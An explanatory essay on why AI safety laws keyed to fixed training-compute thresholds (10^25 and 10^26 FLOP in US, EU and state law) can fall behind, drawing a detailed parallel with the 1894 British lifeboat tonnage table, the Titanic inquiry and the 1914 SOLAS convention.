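# Why safety rules tied to fixed scale thresholds fall behind fast-growing AI systems

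## What a scale threshold is and where AI law uses one

A scale threshold is a size above which a legal rule applies or becomes stricter. The size may be a ship's tonnage, the number of parameters in an AI model, or the amount of computation used to train it. Since 2023, the United States government, the European Union and three American states have used training computation to decide which AI models their safety rules cover, usually with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers whose models exceed the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report incidents, while developers whose models stay below it have few obligations under these rules.

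A threshold written into law stays fixed while AI developers find ways to get more ability out of the same computation and train ever larger models. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about how long a fixed threshold can identify the models that matter. The same problem arose with British safety rules of 1894, which set the number of lifeboats on a ship by its tonnage. Ships later grew larger than the rules were written for.

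### Why regulators measure size

These laws aim to prevent large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human direction. Nobody can measure that risk directly from a model, because it depends on what the model can do, who gets hold of it and how well society can defend itself. Rule-makers therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.

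*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of this approach, splits the regulator's job into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold on that metric, and what to require of developers above it. Separating these questions helps because a legislature can get one right and another wrong. For example, computation might be a sensible metric even if 10^26 is the wrong threshold, or the threshold might be fine but trigger duties that are far too heavy for so rough a metric.

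Proxies of this kind are common in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act classes online platforms as "very large" if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires those platforms to assess the risks they create. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. In both cases, regulators use the threshold to select what needs closer examination, and any further action depends on what that examination finds.

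### Counting training compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. One such step, on numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model. It is easy to confuse with speed, because chip makers rate their processors in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and processor speed to how fast the car goes. Heim and Koessler give the conversion for one common processor, Nvidia's A100, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. Ten thousand A100s running constantly at that speed would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

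For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 comes from the work done for each parameter on each token. Running the text forward through the model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A worked case from the European Commission's guidelines for AI developers, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

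6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another model in the guidelines has only 1 billion parameters but took 370,000 processor-hours to train, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It has about a quarter of the first model's parameters but used nearly nine times the training compute, so parameter count, often quoted as a model's "size", can be a poor guide to training compute.

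The formula covers one training run, but most models are trained in several stages. After pre-training, the long first run on a mass of text, developers fine-tune the model on narrower material and train it further with rewards for good answers. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training alone. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and many companies might fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting it would mean measuring the total again each time.

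The European Commission (2025) took the opposite approach in its July 2025 guidelines, which ask developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the production of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, when they train a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model (distillation), the computation behind the parent. They may use any estimation method accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is slightly over the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought such details hardly mattered while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, since a model near the threshold would soon have successors well past it.

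### The lines in present law

The first threshold of this kind to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was set above any model then in existence, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, which ended the federal threshold before anyone could learn much from it.

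The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower and gives it a different legal role. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The developer can contest the presumption in that notice by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations,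 as a sign that a model producing language, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of models above this lower threshold have lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

The EU AI Act uses a fixed threshold to identify "the most advanced models", but those models are different each year and the threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. Heim and Koessler read the Act as requiring the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models.

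The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gives the EU's AI Office new inspection powers. It does not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the duties attached to it, or Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model. The Commission also keeps its power to revise the threshold.

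California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model must publish a short report with each new release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

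The law places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The plan must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide when a model's capabilities have become dangerous, and what the company does when a model reaches them. So although compute determines whether the law applies, the precautions depend on the company's own assessments. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

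New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law. New York's RAISE Act began with two tests for a model, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but the final version adopts California's definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a $500 million revenue test replaced the cost test for developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the Illinois law very similar to the other two in scope and substance, with the large exception that it also requires outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats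 them as a de facto national standard. The second description fits better when it comes to which models the laws cover, so if California's threshold is in the wrong place, the other two states' thresholds probably are too.

| Law | Date | Compute line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological training data | Notify the government of training; report on security of model weights; share results of adversarial tests | Revoked January 2025 | Heim and Koessler; *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
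| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties apply from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; line unchanged by the 2026 amendments | European Commission; European Union |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 10^26 | All: release reports, incident reports. Above $500 million revenue: risk plan and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; National Law Review |
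| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 10^26, following California | Disclosures, risk documents and incident reports, with most duties above $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | MultiState; National Law Review |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 6 July 2026 | Scope very similar to California's | Release and incident reports; large developers also need a risk plan and a yearly outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; plan and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | DLA Piper; Davis Wright Tremaine |

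### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's case for counting operations starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. More compute lowers loss, and models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures can do more harm.

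Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute with little effort, from the model's design or from records of processor use, and the result is a single number. Large training runs tie up tens of thousands of processors, so companies plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions while the model is still being made. The obvious precaution is strong security against theft, which comes too late if the developer adds it after someone has copied the model.

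Outsiders can check how much compute a developer has used. A cloud company that rents out the processors knows how much a customer has used without seeing the model's design or its training data. Compute thresholds are also hard to cheat, because with a given method, cutting compute to stay under the threshold produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability that the test was meant to detect.

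Finally, training with more compute costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices and counting only the final large training run. University groups and small start-ups rarely spend that much, so a high threshold generally exempts them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this protection weakens over time. The computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning processors had been doubling about every 2.1 years, so more developers can afford to reach any fixed threshold. Their estimate also suggests that New York's abandoned $100 million test would have exempted some models trained with just over 10^26 operations.

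Each alternative lacks one of these advantages. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but there is little historical data to support them. Capability tests track risk more closely than compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and failing to elicit an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The number of users is unknown before release. Developers can change a model's parameter count without much changing what it can do. "Effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for improvements in training methods, has no agreed method of measurement and may require companies to reveal trade secrets.

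So Heim and Koessler's argument is comparative, and they claim little for compute as a measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and each link is loose. They call compute "a very crude proxy" and concede that its connection with risk is the most contested part of their case. Sara Hooker, to whom they were partly replying, had argued in 2024 that such thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and much of the case for fixed thresholds depends on that forecast.

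They therefore propose that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Compute should be a first filter that selects models for notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should then determine what safeguards a developer needs. A developer might have to take some precautions from the start, but should be able to drop them if the tests show that the model is safe. Most AI rules should not depend on compute, because a small model can infringe copyright and a hiring tool can discriminate however little computation went into it.

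Using a compute threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute does not measure risk. A filter does not need to measure risk, as long as it lets few dangerous models through without imposing too great a burden. But one of its two errors is more serious than the other. A harmless model above the line means some testing and paperwork for its developer, while a dangerous model below it may never get the tests that would have shown the danger.

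### How a fixed line can fail

A threshold is under-inclusive when it misses cases that carry the risk. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biology, clearly to avoid this problem, since specialised tools there need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 is only a partial remedy, because the Commission or its scientific panel must first notice the model.

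The opposite error is over-inclusion, where a threshold covers models that carry no such risk. This becomes more likely as computation gets cheaper and models that were once the most advanced become ordinary. European developers can avoid this by rebutting the presumption. SB 53's definition of a frontier model allows no rebuttal, although the law's heavier duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

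A threshold can also cover the right models and still become inadequate if it adds no duties as those models grow. None of the laws in the table has a higher compute threshold than the one that triggers its main duties. Under SB 53, a model trained with 10^28 operations is a frontier model, just like one trained with slightly more than 10^26. Duties to assess and mitigate risk can still require more for the larger model, since they depend on what the assessment finds, but the threshold itself requires nothing more. The British lifeboat table of 1894 lacked this flexibility. It set a number of boats for each tonnage class, and its classes stopped at 10,000 tons.

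## The British lifeboat table of 1894 and the Titanic

The British liner Titanic struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours, with the loss of about 1,500 lives. She carried 2,201 people and had lifeboat space for only 1,178, but she had more boats than British law required. The law used a table from 1894 that set the same requirement for a ship of 46,000 tons as for one of 10,000. Lord Mersey, who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, questioned the officials responsible for the table at the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of merchant shipping. He traced the table's history in *Board of Trade's Administration*, a chapter of his report.

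### Why the table counted tons

The table's predecessor had failed in much the same way, because the Passengers Act of 1855 never required a ship to carry boats for more than 216 people. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (*Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*) that the old scale ended at "1,500 tons and upwards", so an 8,000-ton ship could sail with boats for only 216 people.

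Three of the Board's principal officers reviewed the rules in 1886. They gave the example of an emigrant ship with 1,000 passengers and 200 crew, which could lawfully leave port without boat places for 984 of them. Although the officers noted that the Atlantic emigrant trade had recently lost remarkably few lives, they wanted to double the required boats and have owners add collapsible boats and rafts until there was room for everyone aboard.

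A House of Commons committee under Lord Charles Beresford looked at the question again in 1887. Its members accepted that many passenger ships could not carry enough wooden boats to take everyone off in bad weather, that crews were too small to man so many, and that a ship might sink before its crew could lower them all. But they also thought that accidents probably happened as often in moderate weather as in bad, and that a shortage of boats caused panic. They therefore wanted the law to require whatever mix of boats and other equipment would best protect everyone aboard in moderate weather.

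Parliament responded with the Merchant Shipping (Life Saving Appliances) Act of 1888. The Act left the numbers to the Board of Trade, advised by a committee of shipowners, shipbuilders, ships' masters, seamen and underwriters. The first rules took effect in 1890 and set the number of boats on passenger and emigrant ships by gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume.

Sir Walter Howell, who ran the Board's Marine Department in 1912, had been secretary to that advisory committee. *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell, recalled*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, records Mersey and the Attorney-General repeatedly asking him why the committee had based its rule on tonnage when its purpose was to save people. Howell said the Board had told the committee to divide ships into classes, which the committee took to mean classes by size. He said the committee had also considered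 a rule based on people and found it impracticable. Asked why it thought tonnage better, he replied, "Because they thought so, I suppose," and when pressed further he went back to the instruction about classes. The Attorney-General pointed out that a rule could have classes and still be based on the number of passengers, and Howell conceded that it could.

The rules for cargo ships offer a better explanation. A foreign-going cargo steamer had to carry enough boats on each side for everyone aboard, which gave it twice as many places as people. That was easy with only a crew to provide for. The committee believed that boats for everyone on an emigrant ship would clutter the decks and get in the way of working the ship. Mersey observed that, as far as boats went, a man was safer on a cargo ship than on an emigrant ship.

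Tonnage seems to have been a proxy for how many boats a ship could conveniently carry, and only loosely for how many its passengers needed. That makes it a stranger choice than training compute. Regulators use compute because nobody can measure a model's danger directly, whereas the number of people a liner could carry was written on its passenger certificate.

The Merchant Shipping Act of 1894 replaced the 1888 Act, and a revised lifeboat table came into force on 1 June. *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell, cont*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, gives a new top row as the only change to the scale. The 1890 scale ended at "9,000 and upwards", with 14 boats under davits, the small cranes that swing a boat out and lower it. The new one ended at "10,000 and upwards", with 16. Questioned by Thomas Scanlan, a lawyer at the inquiry, Howell agreed that the new row added places for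 about 40 people.

The Lucania, the largest liner afloat in 1894, was 12,952 tons, already well above the threshold for the table's top row. Howell insisted that the committee had known about her and meant the row to cover her. Her certificate allowed 1,857 passengers and crew, but the rules could require at most 962 places on such a ship, enough for about half of them. The table was therefore inadequate for the largest ships from the start, and the known gap widened as liners grew.

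An MP speaking for the shipping industry told Parliament in October 1912 that the rules provided boats or rafts for everyone on 90 per cent of Britain's foreign-going passenger and emigrant steamers (Hansard, 1912). The other 10 per cent included the ships that carried the most people.

### The arithmetic for the Titanic

The Titanic's gross tonnage was 46,328, which put her in the top row. She needed at least 16 boats under davits, with a total capacity of at least 5,500 cubic feet. If those boats could not hold everyone, an emigrant ship also had to carry further boats or rafts, but only up to three-quarters of the table's figure. The rules allowed roughly 10 cubic feet per person:

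5,500 + (¾ × 5,500) = 9,625 cubic feet

9,625 ÷ 10 ≈ 962 places

Some accounts give the requirement as 990 places, but Mersey's report gives 962. The higher number matches the capacity of the 16 wooden boats that hung in the Titanic's davits. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* lists 14 lifeboats for 65 people each and two emergency boats for 40 each, which comes to 990. Four collapsible boats for 47 each brought the total to 1,178.

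The legal minimum of lifeboat space would have held 44 per cent of the people aboard that night. If the ship had been full, with the 3,547 people she could lawfully carry, it would have held 27 per cent.

Under Rule 12, a ship with efficient watertight compartments needed only half of the supplementary boats, which would have cut the Titanic's requirement to 756 places. Her owners, the White Star Line, never applied for this concession, and hardly any other owners did.

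American and German law also used gross tonnage as the proxy, and neither required boats for everyone aboard. But their scales required more lifeboat capacity on large ships than the British scale did. Figures given to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry for two large German liners put the British requirement at 9,625 cubic feet for each ship, the American at 11,520 and the German at 13,343. The two liners appear to have carried fewer boats than the German scale required.

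The Board's guidance on engine-room crews also had an open-ended top row, which suggested seven engineers for "600 and over" nominal horsepower. The Titanic had a nominal horsepower of 6,906 and carried about 32 engineers. Nobody at the inquiry thought that too few. For engineers, the owners' judgment had made up for the missing rows, as Chalmers argued it did for boats.

### The attempt to extend the table

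Liners grew little between 1894 and 1901. Then the Celtic passed 20,000 tons, and by 1904 there were three ships of that size. That year the Marine Department asked Chalmers whether larger ships needed more boats, and he advised against any change. The Lusitania and Mauretania followed in about 1907, at more than 30,000 tons each.

The Board could have changed the table without much difficulty. It drafted its own rules and laid them before Parliament, where they became law after about 40 days unless the House objected. It changed other lifeboat rules this way in 1909 and 1910, including those on motor lifeboats and how to stow boats.

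Plans for the Olympic, the Titanic's sister ship, finally prompted a review. Chalmers considered her 45,000 tons "rather a jump" from the Lusitania and thought it prudent to consult the Merchant Shipping Advisory Committee, which by then advised the Board on such rules. MPs had also begun asking questions. In November 1910 one asked about the Olympic's 14 lifeboats, and the Board answered that these and two ordinary boats would give her 9,752 cubic feet of capacity, more than the rules required. The margin was 127 cubic feet, or room for about 12 people.

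On 15 February 1911 another MP, Mr Bottomley, asked when the Board had last revised its lifeboat rules and whether it would revise them again now that ships were larger. Mr Buxton, the President of the Board of Trade, replied that the last revision was in 1894 and that he would refer the matter to the Advisory Committee (Hansard, 1911).

By 3 March the Board's principal officers in Glasgow, London and Liverpool had each suggested a large increase. Its principal ship surveyor, Mr Archer, drew up the strictest scale, under which a ship of the Titanic's size would have needed 24,937 cubic feet of boats, enough for everyone aboard in April 1912. But Archer also wanted a bigger discount for watertight compartments, to encourage owners to build ships that would stay afloat, and this would have reduced the requirement to 1,750 places. On 4 April 1911 the Board asked the Advisory Committee how to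 extend the table to ships of 50,000 tons and more, and whether ships with efficient compartments should be exempt from carrying supplementary boats.

The answer came on 4 July, in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*. The members began by saying that passenger numbers do not necessarily rise in proportion to tonnage, and that tonnage has no fixed relation to the deck space available for boats. They kept tonnage as the measure even though, by their own account, it was a poor guide to how many boats a ship needed and how many she could hold.

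A proposed revision divided the table's old top row into five. A ship of 45,000 tons or more would still have 16 boats under davits, plus eight that the crew could attach to the same davits after lowering the first boats. All 24 boats together would need a capacity of 8,300 cubic feet. Mersey remarked that tonnage had risen about fourfold but boat capacity by only about half.

The usual three-quarters supplement would have raised the requirement to 14,525 cubic feet, or 1,452 places. But the subcommittee wanted to exempt ships that had both efficient watertight compartments and wireless telegraphy. Mersey thought the Titanic probably met the first condition and certainly met the second. With the exemption, the ship's legal minimum under the new scale would have been 830 places, and White Star could legally have removed boats for 348 people.

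The various rules and proposals, as the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry recorded them, compare as follows for a ship of her size:

| Rule or proposal | Boat capacity (cubic feet) | Places | Share of the 3,547 people she could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of 1894 | 9,625 | 962 | 27% |
| Rules of 1894, with the Rule 12 discount | 7,562 | 756 | 21% |
| Archer's scale, February 1911 | 24,937 | about 2,490 | 70% |
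| Archer's scale, with his discount | about 17,500 | 1,750 | 49% |
| Advisory Committee, July 1911 | 14,525 | 1,452 | 41% |
| Advisory Committee, with its exemption | 8,300 | 830 | 23% |
| Boats the Titanic carried | 11,325 | 1,178 | 33% |

Alexander Carlisle, one of the ten men who signed the subcommittee's report, thought the Titanic had too few boats. He had been general manager of Harland and Wolff, which built the ship. In *Testimony of Alexander Carlisle, cont*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, he said he joined the committee two days before it finished. He said the chairman told him that it would be unfair to impose his ideas on existing ships, and that the other members had no doubt big ships would carry more boats than the minimum. Carlisle told them he was not satisfied but signed anyway, and he told the inquiry, "I was very soft the day I signed that."

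Carlisle had also ordered davits for the Titanic that could each handle four boats. When he left the firm in June 1910, White Star had not decided how many boats to fit, and he believed its directors were waiting to see what the Board of Trade would require. The Board's adviser saw no need for a stricter rule because owners were already exceeding the existing one. If Carlisle was right, White Star and the Board were each leaving the decision to the other.

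After July 1911 the Board turned to a problem with its other measurement, the cubic capacity of the boats. An owner could meet the rules with very deep boats that had the required volume but could not properly carry the matching number of people. Howell told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that officials at the main ports ran experiments until late in the year to find the right ratio of depth to breadth. Archer's department drafted an amendment in January 1912, and Captain Young, who had succeeded Chalmers, considered it during February and March. Howell approved a reply to the Advisory Committee on 4 April, just before the Easter recess.

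The Board sent that reply on 16 April, the day after news of the sinking arrived. Despite the suspicious timing, Mersey was satisfied from the Board's minutes that officials had decided on the letter before the disaster. The Board asked the committee to reconsider, called for a "very careful and thorough revision" of the table, and asked whether a new scale should apply to ships already built. The letter contained no new rule, and the table was still unchanged fourteen months after Buxton's answer in Parliament.

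In the Commons that May, Major Archer-Shee accused Buxton of neglect for ignoring his own advisers for ten months. Hansard (1912) records him saying that their proposals would have increased boat and raft capacity on the largest ships by nearly 50 per cent. He left out the exemption. Because of it, White Star would almost certainly not have had to add any boats even if the Board had adopted the committee's advice the day it arrived, so the weakness of the proposal mattered more than the delay.

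### The officials' defence

Chalmers gave the inquiry seven reasons for leaving the table alone. Atlantic liners had an excellent safety record, and he did not think a government department should impose new rules while that record lasted. Larger ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments. Shipping companies had agreed on fixed routes that reduced the risk of collision and avoided ice and fog, and wireless now let a ship in trouble call for help. Sixteen boats, with the supplementary ones, were the most a crew could launch quickly or stow without crowding the deck. More boats would need more seamen, who would have nothing else to do on the voyage. Finally, owners were already providing more than the law required.

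Several of these reasons support one another. If a damaged liner could stay afloat for hours on a busy route, other ships would arrive in time, and a few boats could ferry people across in several trips. Howell cited the 1909 case of the Republic, in which wireless had been "of the greatest service". On that view, lifeboat places for everyone at once would be needed only in an emergency that better construction had made very unlikely, but the Titanic sank before any ship reached her.

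The British merchant fleet had become safer. The shipping industry's spokesman told Parliament that its annual deaths had fallen from about 2,000 to 700 in twenty years, while the number of voyages had greatly increased. But that record mostly reflected how rarely ships were lost. It was little help in estimating how many people would die if a very large liner sank, and that number grew as ships got bigger. The three officials of 1886 had also seen a good safety record, and they had still recommended twice as many boats.

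Chalmers's limit of 16 boats was less well supported. In its letter of 16 April, the Board said it saw no difficulty in fitting more than eight pairs of davits on each side of a new ship, provided the builders knew the rules before drawing up the plans. Young told the inquiry that the Titanic should have had at least 26 boats, according to the West Coast Times' *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912). *Proposed Extension of Boat Scale*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, also gives 26 for ships of 45,000 tons and more. Chalmers himself did not think it would have been difficult in practice to fit more boats to the Titanic without crowding her decks.

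Chalmers's argument about the owners was stronger. He said that if the Board referred the table to the Advisory Committee, the committee would propose a lower requirement than owners were already meeting by choice, and the proposal of 1911 supports this. Mersey asked why, in that case, there should be a scale at all. Chalmers answered that the old scale of 1855 had needed replacing but the present one went as far as he wanted. After the disaster, he still thought that enough boats for a 10,000-ton ship were enough for a 50,000-ton ship "for all practical purposes".

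Mersey's verdict in the report was milder than many MPs wanted. He found "much force" in Chalmers's explanation but concluded that it did not justify the delay. He reasoned that boats that were enough for 10,000-ton ships in 1894 could not still have been enough in 1910, when shipyards were building ships of 45,000 tons. He also argued that some owners had recognised that the requirement was too low and exceeded it, and that the Board had itself begun to revise the rules before Chalmers retired. The first of these further points is weaker, since Chalmers thought that owners fitted extra boats to attract passengers, but the second is hard to answer. During the hearings, Mersey had also said that the Board should have made a table with rows up to 50,000 tons at some point in the 18 years after 1894.

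### What more boats could have done

The Titanic's lifeboats limited how many people could survive the sinking, though they had nothing to do with its cause. Mersey (1912), in *Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering*, blamed the collision on excessive speed. The ship carried 2,201 people but had only 1,178 lifeboat places, so 1,023 people had no place even if the crew filled every boat.

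The crew did not fill the lifeboats. Papers Past's *Points in the Findings*, a newspaper summary of the inquiry's conclusions, gives the number saved as 711, which is 467 fewer than the boats could hold. Filling every place might therefore have prevented up to about a third of the deaths, without any change to the table.

Chalmers took the empty places as support for his view. He thought the officers had sent the first boats away part-full because they knew there were more, and that with fewer boats they would have filled each one and perhaps saved more people. Scanlan replied that the Titanic had too few places for everyone, so the officers could hardly have felt they had boats to spare. Chalmers agreed that this defeated his argument but said he still believed it. Mersey drew the opposite conclusion during the hearings, that if boats usually left so empty, a ship would need nearly a third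 more places than people.

Time was a harder limit. The crew had time to launch only 18 of the 20 boats, and the last two floated off as the ship sank. The Advisory Committee had proposed extra boats that would share the same davits, and these might never have left the deck. Boats with their own davits could have been lowered at the same time as the others, but only with enough trained people to lower and handle them. Boats and rafts that floated free would still have given people in the water something to climb onto.

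Getting to the boats was also difficult. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry found that 62 per cent of first-class passengers survived, but only 25 per cent of third-class passengers did. More lifeboat places would have done little to help people who did not reach the boat deck in time.

The sea was also unusually calm. George Terrell, an MP who had served in the merchant navy, told the Commons that liners now carried their boats 60 to 70 feet above the water, where a rolling ship would smash them against its side. If the ship leaned to one side, the crew could not lower the boats on the other. Beresford, whose committee had called for protection for everyone in 1887, now warned MPs not to "overdo the boats" and said that crews could lower them on fewer than one day in twelve. But the risk of losing the use of half the boats was also a reason to carry more of them, and the cargo-ship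 rule already addressed it by requiring enough places on each side for everyone.

The Titanic's lifeboats had no room for at least 1,023 of the people aboard. Boats for everyone would have removed that limit, and the weather that night allowed a crew to use them. It is impossible to say how many more people would have lived, because that depends on how fast a better-equipped and better-trained crew could have worked.

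In June 1912 Mersey still had "serious doubts" about requiring lifeboats for every person aboard, but by the end of July he had largely overcome them. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations* call for lifeboat and raft places based on the number of people a ship is meant to carry rather than its tonnage. There should be enough places for everyone, though the Board could relax the requirement in special cases where it was impracticable. Ships with watertight compartments should no longer be allowed to carry fewer lifeboats. Mersey also wanted trained boat crews, a boat drill at least once a week, and wireless operators on duty day and night.

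The Advisory Committee accepted only part of this. Its chairman, Sir Norman Hill, had called tonnage "the only practical standard" in his testimony to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (*Testimony of Sir Norman Hill, cont*). The committee's report that summer kept tonnage as the basis for the number of boats under davits because, it argued, tonnage reflected how many a ship could safely carry and launch. But it agreed that ships should carry enough additional boats and rafts to bring the total capacity up to the number of people aboard. Mersey's final recommendation was to hold an international conference on lifeboats, watertight compartments, wireless and speed near ice, and such a conference produced the first SOLAS convention in 1914.

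## What the 1914 SOLAS convention changed

Mersey led the British delegation at the conference he had recommended, which opened in London in November 1913. Delegates from 13 countries attended, and on 20 January 1914 they signed the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It based the required number of lifeboat places on the number of people aboard instead of the ship's tonnage.

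### Places for everyone aboard

Under Article XL, as Marine Review (1914) summarised it, a ship could at no point in her voyage carry "a total number of persons greater than that for which accommodation is provided" in her lifeboats and on her rafts. The British table of 1894 had set no such limit. An owner who wanted to carry another 500 people now had to provide another 500 places, whether the ship was of 10,000 tons or 50,000, but never had to provide more places than there were people aboard.

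The convention applied mainly to powered merchant ships carrying more than 12 passengers between countries, according to Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914). Builders had to calculate how much of a ship's length could flood before it sank too deep, and space its watertight bulkheads accordingly. The longest passenger ships had to meet the highest standard. Any merchant ship travelling between countries with 50 or more people aboard needed a wireless set. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* adds that the two highest classes of ship had to keep a continuous wireless watch, and that an international patrol was to warn ships of ice, destroy drifting wrecks and recommend safe routes.

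Some of the rules still depended on a ship's dimensions. Ships of 4,000 tons or more needed three fire pumps and smaller ones two. More importantly, a table reproduced in Marine Review (1914) used the ship's length to set the minimum number of davits, the minimum number of open boats attached to them, and a minimum total boat capacity. The Titanic, with a registered length of 852.5 feet, would have fallen in the row for 820 to 855 feet. That row required 26 sets of davits, 18 open boats and 1,031 cubic metres of boat capacity, or about 36,400 cubic feet. At the old allowance of 10 cubic feet per person:

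36,400 ÷ 10 ≈ 3,640 places

That is close to the 3,547 people she could lawfully carry, so for a ship of her size the new table and the head count led to nearly the same requirement. Where the table required more than the people aboard could use, the head count applied instead.

Length is a reasonable measure of how many davits will fit along a deck. Britain's Merchant Shipping Advisory Committee had defended tonnage on similar grounds. The length table also ended, at 1,030 feet, but a longer ship would still have needed a place for everyone aboard, so exceeding the table's limit would have mattered much less than it did under the 1894 rules.

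### A treaty that hardly anyone enforced

The Spectator (1914) called the convention "a memorable creation" that would open a new era in passenger traffic. On 10 August 1914, Britain passed an Act to carry it out, but the country was already at war. When Britain ratified the convention that December, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, attached a note reserving the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the fighting ended.

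Only four other countries at the conference ratified the convention: the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* also lists separate ratifications for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The United States signed, and its Senate consented in December 1914 on condition that the country could set higher standards for foreign as well as American ships, as the Lyttelton Times' *Safety at Sea* (1914) reported. The treaty record shows no American ratification.

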